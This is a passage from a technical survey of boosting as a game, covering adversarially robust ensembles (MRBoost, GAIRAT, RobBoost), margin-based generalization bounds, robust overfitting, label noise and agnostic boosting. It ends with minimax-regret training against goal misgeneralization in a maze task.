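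Abernethy and colleagues' method still does some reweighting implicitly. With two labels, the cross-entropy of a summed score with margin $m$ is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, and its slope has size $1/(1+e^m)$. An image with margin −2 therefore has a weight of 0.88 in training the new network, while one with margin 2 has a weight of only 0.12. MRBoost computes the loss from the new network's scores alone, so earlier mistakes affect the choice of perturbations but not the weight of an image.

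Zhang and colleagues tried both ways of computing the loss, which is the closest thing to a test of the example weights. These are the accuracies under PGD after five rounds:

| Loss | From the new network's scores | From the summed scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary cross-entropy** | 52.52% | 53.28% |
| **MRBoost's loss** | 54.42% | 54.00% |

The implicit weights raise robust accuracy by 0.8 points with the ordinary loss and lower it by 0.4 with the new one. In both cases they lower accuracy on clean images, by 3.0 and 1.5 points respectively. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because a network trained on the summed scores also learns to complement the others instead of classifying well by itself. No experiment in either paper compares the multiplicative weights from the theorem with equal weights.

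A second shortcut is to attack the new network along with the earlier ones. The committed-adversary condition then no longer ensures that a good response exists, because the perturbations aren't fixed before the network trains. But the adversary gets something in return, because it can now play one perturbation per image instead of a distribution. Suppose that in round $t$ it picks the perturbation $x'_t$ that fools the most of the first $t$ classifiers, and call that number $W_t$. Of the classifiers that $x'_t$ fools, at most $W_{t-1}$ are among the first $t-1$, so

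$$W_t\le W_{t-1}+\mathbf 1\{h_t(x'_t)\ne y\}.$$

Summing this over $T$ rounds shows that the number of classifiers that misclassify any given perturbation is at most the number of rounds in which the newest classifier was wrong at $x'_t$. If it was wrong in fewer than half of the rounds, the majority vote is correct on the whole perturbation set.

This also fixes the earlier example of one image with three perturbations, where the learner alternated between two classifiers forever. If the attack includes the newest classifier and ties again go to the lowest number, the learner makes a mistake in the first round, then adds the second and third classifiers without one, and the vote is correct on every perturbation. The argument requires an exact attack that counts mistakes, while MRBoost uses PGD on summed scores, so the argument doesn't guarantee that the trained networks are robust. It still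 suggests that this shortcut is less harmful than dropping the example weights.

Boosting's theorems still hold when each network starts from the previous one's parameters, since they don't depend on how the weak learner finds its classifier. Starting this way raised the final accuracy under attack by 0.3 points for MRBoost and 0.4 for the earlier method. The gain may partly reflect longer training, because the fifth network's parameters have then been trained for 500 passes through the data instead of 100. It is unclear whether Abernethy and colleagues did the same, because they describe doing so in their text, but their pseudocode starts every network from zero.

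Freezing the earlier networks' scores is riskier. Suppose the earlier networks have a total margin of 1 on the clean image and −1 at some perturbation, where the new network has a margin of 0.5. Using the stored scores gives a total of 1.5, but the true total is −0.5, so the ensemble misclassifies the perturbed image. The training objective is then no longer the ensemble's robust loss, and a low value doesn't guarantee that the ensemble is robust. Zhang and colleagues' implementation recomputes the earlier scores on the perturbed image and weights all networks equally, so its 53.28% doesn't show how much freezing hurts.

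Boosting also assumes that training on the examples the ensemble gets wrong helps. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) tests a related idea in an ablation, though its method isn't boosting. The method takes eight trained ResNet-20s, finds perturbations that harm their average, and trains one of the networks further on each perturbed image. Accuracy under PGD was 46.25% when the assignment favored networks that were already better at the image, 42.60% when it was random, and 41.31% when it favored the networks that were worst at the image. This doesn't refute boosting, because a boosted network is new and hasn't already failed on these images, but hard examples evidently don't help every network that trains on them.

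The same experiments are a reason to be careful with MRBoost's numbers, because the ensembles with averaged outputs lost between 2 and 8 points when the attack changed from PGD to AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues tested their single networks with AutoAttack but their boosted ensembles only with PGD, so the 2.1-point lead over the ResNet-152 could shrink or grow under the stronger attack.

### Adding example weights to adversarial training

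Other researchers kept the example weights and dropped the vote. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), or GAIRAT, trains a single network on perturbed images and gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. It cites AdaBoost as a method that also selects harder examples. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\omega_i\,L(\theta,x'_i,y_i),$$

where $x'_i$ is the perturbed image that PGD finds. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) explains, the distance to the boundary is hard to measure, so GAIRAT counts how many PGD steps it takes to fool the network. The fewer steps, the larger the weight $\omega_i$. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021), which proposes a successor, adds that the weights are scaled to an average of 1, and that training begins with a period of equal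 weights. If three images have unscaled weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, for example, the scaled weights are 2, 1 and 0.

These weights depend only on the current network, whereas in boosting a no-regret adversary sets them using every round so far. Training also produces a single network instead of a vote among classifiers, so later classifiers cannot make up for the mistakes of earlier ones.

Zhang and colleagues included GAIRAT in their tests of WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's CW attack compares the scores of the right label and a wrong one instead of maximizing cross-entropy.

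| Training method | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary adversarial training** | 86.31% | 54.12% | 53.75% | 53.28% | 50.13% |
| **GAIRAT** | 83.91% | 58.99% | 58.97% | 49.44% | 44.04% |

Under PGD, GAIRAT seems almost five points better than ordinary adversarial training, but under AutoAttack it is six points worse. CW also reveals the problem, but running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 does not. Zhang and colleagues suspect that GAIRAT makes the gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the harmful perturbations. Another possible reason is that GAIRAT gives little weight to images that resist PGD for many steps, so training does little to protect them from attacks that PGD misses.

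Unlike the weights in boosting, GAIRAT's depend on an attack that can fail, and the attack's errors affect how the network is trained. The drop isn't inevitable, however. A GAIRAT network trained with extra data has 59.64% accuracy on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. But a network of the same design, trained with extra data and without GAIRAT's weights, has 59.53%, so the weights make little difference even in this case.

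### Ensembles with a computable worst case

Some classifiers allow a guaranteed bound on the damage that any perturbation can do. Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, used such bounds to weight the members of an ensemble. For each network $t$, image and wrong label, known methods give a vector $A_t$ and a number $c_t$ such that the right label's score exceeds the wrong label's by at least $c_t+A_t\cdot\Delta$ for every allowed change $\Delta$. If each pixel may change by $\varepsilon$, a weighted sum of networks keeps a lead of at least

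$$\sum_t a_tc_t-\varepsilon\Big\|\sum_t a_tA_t\Big\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries.

The sum can be safe even if no member is. For example, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, two networks with $c_1=c_2=0.15$, $A_1=(1,1)$ and $A_2=(1,-1)$ each have a guaranteed lead of $0.15-0.2=-0.05$, which is negative and so doesn't establish that either is safe. Their average has the vector $(1,0)$ because their sensitivities to the second pixel cancel, so its guaranteed lead is $0.15-0.1=0.05$.

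The algorithm, RobBoost, picks the weights $a_t$ that make these leads as large as possible over the training set. Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh compared it with equal weights for 12 networks on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10, and measured the verified error, the share of test images without a guarantee. On MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.3$, the error was 38.60% with equal weights and 36.61% with RobBoost. On CIFAR-10, RobBoost lowered it from 51.68% to 49.51% at $\varepsilon=2/255$, but only from 74.50% to 74.27% at $\varepsilon=8/255$. When five CIFAR-10 networks shared one design, RobBoost did no better than equal weights. These comparisons directly test how much the learner's weighting of the classifiers matters, and it lowered the verified error by at most about two percentage points.

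A second version trains the networks one after another, as boosting does, and each new network is trained to improve the guaranteed leads of the current sum. On MNIST, the verified error fell from 39.8% with one network to 34.6%, and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it fell from 51.18% to 49.55%. Most of the improvement came from the first two or three networks. Like Abernethy and colleagues' method, this version stores information about the earlier networks. Their stored scores describe only the clean image, but $A_t$ and $c_t$ hold for the whole perturbation set, so the guarantee still holds.

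Decision stumps do even better, because one can compute the worst perturbation exactly. Andriushchenko and Hein studied robust boosting of stumps and trees in 2019. Each stump looks at one feature, so the score of a vote is a sum of functions, one per feature. An adversary that may change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$ can therefore minimize each function on its own. Each function takes at most one more value than the number of thresholds within the allowed range. With 3,072 features and ten values each, the adversary checks 30,720 values instead of $10^{3072}$ combinations.

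Suppose an input has the features 0.5 and 0.3, the right label is $+$, and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The vote has three stumps:

- Stump 1 has weight 0.4 and answers $+$ if the first feature is above 0.45.
- Stump 2 has weight 0.3 and answers $+$ if the first feature is below 0.55.
- Stump 3 has weight 0.3 and answers $+$ if the second feature is above 0.1.

The margin is 1. Lowering the first feature to 0.4 flips stump 1, and raising it to 0.6 flips stump 2, but no value of the first feature flips both. The first feature thus contributes at least $-0.4+0.3=-0.1$, and the second always contributes 0.3, so the worst margin is 0.2 and the vote is robust. A simpler rule adds up the weights of all stumps with a threshold within reach. That sum is 0.7, more than half the margin, so the simpler rule can't establish that the vote is robust.

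A tree can use several features, and different trees can share a feature, so minimizing feature by feature no longer works. The sum of the trees' lowest reachable outputs is still a valid lower bound, but it may be too pessimistic. If one tree's output falls from 1 to −0.5 only when a feature goes down, and another's does so only when the same feature goes up, the bound is −1 although the true minimum is 0.5.

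With stumps, a booster can choose each new classifier by its exact effect on the worst-case loss, which no booster of large neural networks can do. However, a stump classifies a photograph using a single color value.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

*RobustBench* describes a leaderboard whose organizers run AutoAttack and also accept results from attacks designed for a particular defense. The leaderboard ranks each model by the lowest accuracy found. In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 ranking for changes of up to 8/255 had 99 entries, all of them neural networks and none a boosted ensemble. One title, *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, uses "boosting" only to mean improving.

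The leader on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 was a single WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, trained with 300 million synthetic images. Its accuracy was 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack, compared with 44.04% under attack for Mądry and colleagues' method. The CIFAR-100 leader was also a single network, with 42.66% accuracy under attack.

The sixth- and eighth-ranked entries on CIFAR-10 each combine an accurate network with a robust one. The better mixture had 95.19% accuracy on clean images and 69.71% under attack. A single network with the same design as the mixture's robust member, trained with the same number of synthetic images, had 93.25% and 70.69%. The mixture is therefore more accurate on clean images but slightly less robust, whereas boosting aims to increase robustness.

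More data has so far helped more than boosting. A single PreActResNet-18, closely related to the networks in MRBoost, had an accuracy of 58.50% after training with 100 million synthetic images. That is four points higher than MRBoost's five networks achieved with the ordinary training set, and those five were tested only against PGD.

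## What winning the training game does for unseen data

A vote that is right on every training example has won the boosting game, but it can still be wrong on new inputs, as a lookup table of the training examples would be. Boosting seems especially prone to this because every round makes the vote more complicated. In their first analysis of AdaBoost, Freund and Schapire bounded the gap between the error on new inputs and the training error by a term of order $\sqrt{Td/n}$, for $T$ rounds, $n$ training examples and classifiers of VC dimension $d$. This term grows with $T$, so it predicts that long runs will overfit, meaning that the error on new inputs should rise while the training error stays low.

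### Margins and new examples

Experiments contradicted this prediction. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) ran AdaBoost with decision trees on the standard "letter" data set. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five trees, the vote made no mistakes on the training set and had a test error of 8.4%. After 1,000 trees, with more than two million nodes in total, the test error was 3.1%.

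The training error could not improve after the fifth round, but the margins did. After five rounds, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did. Schapire and colleagues proved that large margins limit the error on new inputs. Let $H$ be a finite set of classifiers and $\theta$ any margin between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of the training set, every vote over $H$ satisfies

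$$\Pr_{\text{new}}[\text{margin}\le0]\;\le\;\Pr_{\text{train}}[\text{margin}\le\theta]+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n\,\ln|H|}{\theta^2n}+\frac{\ln(e/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The first term on the right is the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\theta$. The second falls with more examples and rises with more available classifiers, but the number of rounds appears nowhere.

The proof approximates the vote by a much smaller one. Hsu's version averages the answers of $K$ classifiers, each drawn at random with probability equal to its voting weight. If an example has a margin above $\theta$ in the full vote, its margin in the small vote is above $\theta/2$ except with probability $e^{-K\theta^2/8}$. There are at most $|H|^K$ small votes, few enough to estimate all their errors reliably from the training set. Choosing $K=8\ln(2n)/\theta^2$ makes the approximation error negligible.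 A vote with large margins is therefore almost as simple as a vote of $K$ classifiers, no matter how many classifiers it contains.

Hsu's proof has explicit constants. With 100,000 training examples, a million available classifiers and $\delta=0.05$, the error on new inputs is at most 16.4% if every training example has a margin above 0.5. If the margins are only above 0.1, the bound is 82%, which is useless. Schapire and colleagues concede that their bounds are too loose for quantitative predictions and use them to explain the shape of the error curves.

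Breiman later proved a bound without the square root for the case where every training margin is above $\theta$. Its main term is of order $\ln(n)\ln|H|/(\theta^2n)$. The largest possible minimum margin is $1-2v$, where $v$ is the value of the game, so a learner who solves the game exactly also gets the best guarantee of this kind. Breiman's arc-gv solves the game, so it was a natural test of the theory.

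### Larger margins, more errors

Breiman compared arc-gv with AdaBoost, using decision trees with a fixed number of leaves. With 16 leaves, arc-gv had larger margins throughout the training set, not just a larger minimum. But its test error was higher in almost every case, and Breiman concluded that the margin explanation was incomplete.

Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment with 500 rounds and confirmed the result. They also found that arc-gv's trees were deeper than AdaBoost's, although all had 16 leaves, so some predictions required longer chains of tests. Each cell of the table lists AdaBoost's figure first and arc-gv's second, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

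| Data set | Test error | Minimum margin | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Breast cancer** | 2.46% / 3.04% | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| **Ionosphere** | 3.46% / 7.69% | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| **Digits 1 and 7** | 0.96% / 1.76% | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| **Digits 4 and 9** | 2.04% / 2.38% | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| **Splice** | 3.18% / 3.45% | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

Allowing deeper trees makes the set $H$ of possible trees larger, and the resulting rise in $\ln|H|$ can cancel the benefit of a larger $\theta$ in the margin bound. Reyzin and Schapire also measured how much worse the individual trees did on test data than on training data. On the breast cancer data, the difference was 3.5 percentage points for AdaBoost's trees and 4.1 for arc-gv's. It was also larger for arc-gv on the other four data sets.

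This explanation fits some rows better than others. On the digits 1 and 7, arc-gv's error is almost twice AdaBoost's, but its trees are only 0.06 levels deeper and their train-test difference is 2.0 points instead of 1.9. The large gap on the ionosphere data, about 2.8 mistakes instead of 1.2, comes from test sets of 36 examples.

For a cleaner comparison, Reyzin and Schapire gave both algorithms equally complex classifiers, decision stumps, and ran 100 rounds, averaging over 100 trials. AdaBoost had a slightly lower test error on four of the five data sets, for example 6.79% against 7.22% on splice. Arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on three of them, but AdaBoost's average margin was two to four times as large on all five. With stumps, arc-gv thus raised the smallest margins while lowering the others, and the 1998 bound, which depends on the whole distribution of margins, no longer favors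 it.

The experiment removes the contradiction but does not confirm the theory. Confirming it would take a case where arc-gv has larger margins throughout, equally complex classifiers, and a lower test error. Reyzin and Schapire found no such case and left open whether one exists. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues later proved a bound sharper than Breiman's that uses a different summary of the margins, and took this as a sign that the minimum margin may not be crucial. In their experiments, AdaBoost usually had a lower test error than LP-AdaBoost, which uses linear programming to maximize the minimum margin.

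### How tight the bounds are now

For a finite set of classifiers, the margin bound has reached its final form, up to constant factors and apart from extremely large samples. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, proved an upper bound that matches an earlier lower bound. If $s$ is the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\theta$, the error on new inputs exceeds $s$ by at most a term of order

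$$\sqrt{s\,\frac{\ln(e/s)\ln|H|}{\theta^2n}}+\frac{\ln(\theta^2n/\ln|H|)\,\ln|H|}{\theta^2n},$$

leaving out the part that depends on $\delta$. The previous best bound, from 2013, had $\ln n$ in place of $\ln(e/s)$. For $s=0.1$ and 100,000 examples, this change makes the square root 1.9 times smaller. The lower bound means that no better guarantee can follow from these quantities alone, so a sharper explanation of boosting would have to use something else about the data or the classifiers.

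For infinite sets of classifiers with VC dimension $d$, Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025), in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*, came close to the known lower bound for AdaBoost. *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (2026) closed the remaining gap. With a weak learner of edge $\gamma$, AdaBoost's worst-case error on new inputs is of order

$$\frac{d\,\ln(\gamma^2n/d)}{\gamma^2n}.$$

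The best guarantee any booster can achieve is of order $d/(\gamma^2n)$, without the logarithmic factor in AdaBoost's bound. For $d=10$, an edge of $\gamma=0.1$ and $n=10^6$ examples, the logarithm is 6.9. Høgsgaard and Larsen show that training AdaBoost on three separate samples and taking a majority vote of the three classifiers removes this factor on average. AdaBoost can therefore win the training game and still use its data less efficiently than possible.

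### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, playing longer often makes the network worse on new inputs. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked the error under a ten-step PGD attack. It reached its lowest value, 43.2% on test images, shortly after the first reduction of the learning rate, at 100 passes through the data. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, although the loss on perturbed training images was still falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every data set they tried:

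| Data set | Limit per pixel value | Lowest test error under attack | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SVHN (house numbers)** | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| **CIFAR-10** | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| **CIFAR-100** | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| **ImageNet** | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The effect was weaker for perturbations limited in Euclidean distance on the three smaller data sets. On CIFAR-10, for example, the error rose from 28.4% to 31.1%. Wider networks were more robust both at their best and at the end of training, but networks of every width were still substantially less robust at the end than at their best.

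The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and kept the version of the network that did best on them. For a PreActResNet-18, this gave a test error of 46.9% under attack, almost the same as the 46.7% of the version that did best on the test images themselves. Penalizing large parameters left the error at 53.0% or more at the end of training, and cutout and mixup, which alter the training images, left it at 48.8% and 49.1% respectively. Only extra images, labeled by an ordinary classifier, clearly improved on early stopping, with an error of 40.2% at the best point in training.

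Early stopping also changed the ranking of training methods. TRADES had reported an error of 43.4%, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance over PGD training. Rice and colleagues got 42.3% with ordinary PGD training by stopping it early, using the same network design and attack. The error of TRADES rose from 44.1% to 50.6% when they ran it to the end.

Later research has not agreed on what causes robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that the effect is severe for large perturbation limits and much less pronounced at 2/255, and it lists label noise among the proposed explanations. An adversary that moves a picture of a cat towards a dog keeps the label "cat", so a large perturbation can make the label less appropriate. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also points to networks memorizing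 examples on which they cannot be robust. It still calls robust overfitting a central failure of adversarial training, which early stopping and parameter averaging only partly relieve. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* claims, based on the BETA experiments, that the non-zero-sum formulation eliminates robust overfitting.

None of these works compares robust overfitting with AdaBoost's behavior, so the comparison here is an interpretation. Both learners can keep improving on the training set after the obvious gains are over. AdaBoost's later rounds increase its margins, and a theorem connects margins to the error on new inputs. A margin is a share of the voting weight, so scaling up all the votes doesn't raise it. But a network that already classifies its training images correctly can lower its cross-entropy just by scaling up its scores, so a falling loss is weaker evidence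 of progress than a rising margin.

Robust overfitting resembles arc-gv's behavior more than AdaBoost's, because arc-gv also does better at the training game and worse on new data. The resemblance is limited, since the evidence against arc-gv comes from comparing it with AdaBoost, while a robustly overfitted network is worse than an earlier version of itself. AdaBoost can also overfit, and Reyzin and Schapire mention cases where its test error rose slightly after an extremely large number of rounds.

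The margin bound extends to perturbed inputs but becomes much weaker. A small random vote now has to approximate the full vote on all $N$ perturbations of an example at once. In Hsu's proof, this replaces $\ln(2n)$ with $\ln(n(N+1))$. For images with $17^{3072}$ perturbations and 100,000 training examples, the logarithm grows from 12.2 to about 8,715, so the same guarantee takes roughly 700 times as many examples. The logarithm grows in proportion to the number of color values in the image. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes earlier work showing that bounds for robust learning must depend on the input dimension unless one assumes additional structure.

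### Mislabeled examples

In the cases so far, the learner could win on the training set. If some labels are wrong, the adversary's reweighting can push the weak learner to fit those errors. Suppose AdaBoost's classifiers all have a weighted error of 0.4, so that each round multiplies the weight of a correctly classified example by 2/3 before rescaling. After 20 rounds, a mislabeled example whose recorded label no classifier predicted has about 130 times the weight of an example whose label 12 of the 20 predicted.

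In 2008, Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved that random label noise can make boosters fail if they build a weighted vote by minimizing a convex function of the unnormalized margins (those not divided by the total voting weight). AdaBoost is one such booster, and its function is $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin. For every such function that meets mild conditions, and every noise rate between 0 and 1/2, they constructed a data set that the booster learns perfectly from clean labels. If each label is flipped at random at that rate, the booster's vote is wrong on half of the clean data. Stopping early or limiting the total voting weight doesn't prevent this.

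A small version has four examples, all labeled $+$: one at $(1,0)$, one at $(0.05,0.25)$ and two at $(0.05,-0.05)$. The learner has two classifiers, which output the first and the second coordinate. The first is right on all four examples. Now take ten copies of each example and flip the label of one copy in every ten. The vote that minimizes the average of $e^{-m}$ gives the classifiers weights of about 1.27 and 2.01. At $(0.05,-0.05)$ its score is

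$$0.05\cdot1.27-0.05\cdot2.01\approx-0.04,$$

so it is wrong on half of the original examples.

The flipped copy of $(1,0)$ causes the failure. A large weight on the first classifier would make that copy's loss enormous, so the booster keeps the weight low. It then uses the second classifier to raise the score at $(0.05,0.25)$, which reduces the loss there by more than it increases the loss at the other two examples.

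The theorem describes a worst case, with data tailored to the booster and the noise rate. It doesn't imply that AdaBoost fails on every data set with wrong labels. Long and Servedio noted that boosters that combine classifiers into a branching program, a kind of decision diagram, can tolerate random label noise. In 2023, Yishay Mansour, Richard Nock and Robert Williamson argued that the failure comes from restricting the learner to a weighted vote, not from the convex loss or from boosting itself.

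Another defense, called smooth boosting, is to cap the weight of each example. If no example may have more than $1/(\alpha n)$ of the weight and a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, the mislabeled examples together have at most $\eta/\alpha$ of the weight. A weak learner with edge $\gamma$ on the true labels then still has an edge of at least $\gamma-\eta/\alpha$ on the given ones. For example, with ten wrong labels among 1,000 examples, an edge of 0.1 and $\alpha=0.2$, the wrong labels get at most 5% of the weight, so an edge of at least 0.05 remains. By Shalev-Shwartz and Singer's result for the capped game, some vote then disagrees with fewer than 20% of the given labels.

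That is much weaker than a perfect vote, and it requires the noise rate to be below the edge. In the four-point example, the edge is 0.025 and the noise rate is 0.1. Since $\alpha$ can't exceed 1, no cap gives a guarantee there.

Agnostic boosting drops the assumption that a perfect classifier exists and compares the learner with the best classifier in a given set $H$. A classifier's correlation is its share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones. An agnostic weak learner must achieve a fixed fraction of the best correlation in $H$, minus a small allowance. If the best classifier is right 90% of the time, its correlation is 0.8, and a learner that must reach a tenth of this needs a correlation of 0.08, or 54% right answers. If two copies of an input have opposite labels and half of the weight each, the best correlation is zero, so the learner doesn't have to beat random guessing.

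The goal is a classifier almost as accurate as the best one in $H$, which here means an error slightly above 10%. Adam Kalai and Varun Kanade showed in 2009 how to achieve this by changing labels instead of weights. Their booster gives each example an importance $w$ between 0 and 1, which is high if the current vote is wrong and low if it is confidently right. It then keeps the label with probability $(1+w)/2$ and flips it otherwise. An example with $w=0$ therefore gets a random label, which gives the learner no information. Every input keeps its original weight, so no mislabeled example can dominate the training set.

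Agnostic boosting used to need far more data than choosing the best classifier in $H$ directly. Direct selection needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best classifier's error, while earlier boosters needed $1/\varepsilon^4$. Udaya Ghai and Karan Singh reduced this to about $1/\varepsilon^3$ in 2024 by reusing examples across rounds. In 2025, Arthur da Cunha and colleagues got close to $1/\varepsilon^2$, but their algorithm takes exponential time. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, $1/\varepsilon^4$ is 100 million examples, $1/\varepsilon^3$ is one million and $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000.

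### Unsolvable training levels

The same problem arises when an adversary chooses whole tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. In most training mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, so a mouse that ran to the corner did almost as well as one that looked for cheese. An adversary could expose the difference by choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

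One version of the adversary tried to minimize the mouse's expected reward. It kept a buffer of training levels, and for most training distributions, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of them. This was true of only about 18% of randomly generated levels with the cheese in the corner, and about 7% of those with the cheese anywhere. The mouse always gets the lowest possible reward in these blocked levels and learns nothing from them. The trained mice did badly even in ordinary levels.

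The remedy was to score levels by regret. In this setting, regret means how far the mouse falls short of the best possible result in the same level:

$$\text{regret}(\pi,\ell)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\ell)-V(\pi,\ell),$$

where $V(\pi,\ell)$ is the expected reward of behavior $\pi$ in level $\ell$. The reward for reaching the cheese in $d$ steps was $0.999^{d-1}$. If the cheese is ten steps away and the mouse never finds it, the regret is 0.991. If walls make the cheese unreachable, the best possible reward is zero and so is the regret. An adversary that maximizes regret therefore has no reason to choose unsolvable levels, and the regret-based adversaries quickly removed them from their buffers.

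Minimizing the worst-case regret also gives a guarantee for new levels. A mouse that sees the layout could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training brings it down to at most $\epsilon$, the mouse's average reward is within $\epsilon$ of optimal on every mixture of the allowed levels. Training on a fixed mixture gives no such guarantee. If levels with the cheese elsewhere are at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training levels, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner can be within $\epsilon$ of optimal during training and still fail later when such levels are common.

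In the experiments, a mouse trained on randomly drawn levels reliably looked for cheese only when about 10% of the levels had the cheese away from its usual place. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. Their weakness is that they depend on the best possible reward in a level, which is usually unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated it from the highest reward the mouse had ever obtained in that level, so the estimate could not distinguish a solvable level the mouse had never solved from an unsolvable one. In a harder task with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse with this estimate than training on random levels, but it worked well with the exact best reward, which the researchers computed by searching the possible routes.

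Similarly, an agnostic weak learner isn't required to do well where no classifier could. But measuring regret separately on each example would not protect a booster from wrong labels. If some classifier in the set predicts an example's wrong label, the best possible loss on that example is zero, so the regret equals the loss. The adversary would still choose that example unless a cap or a comparison across many examples stopped the weight from concentrating there.
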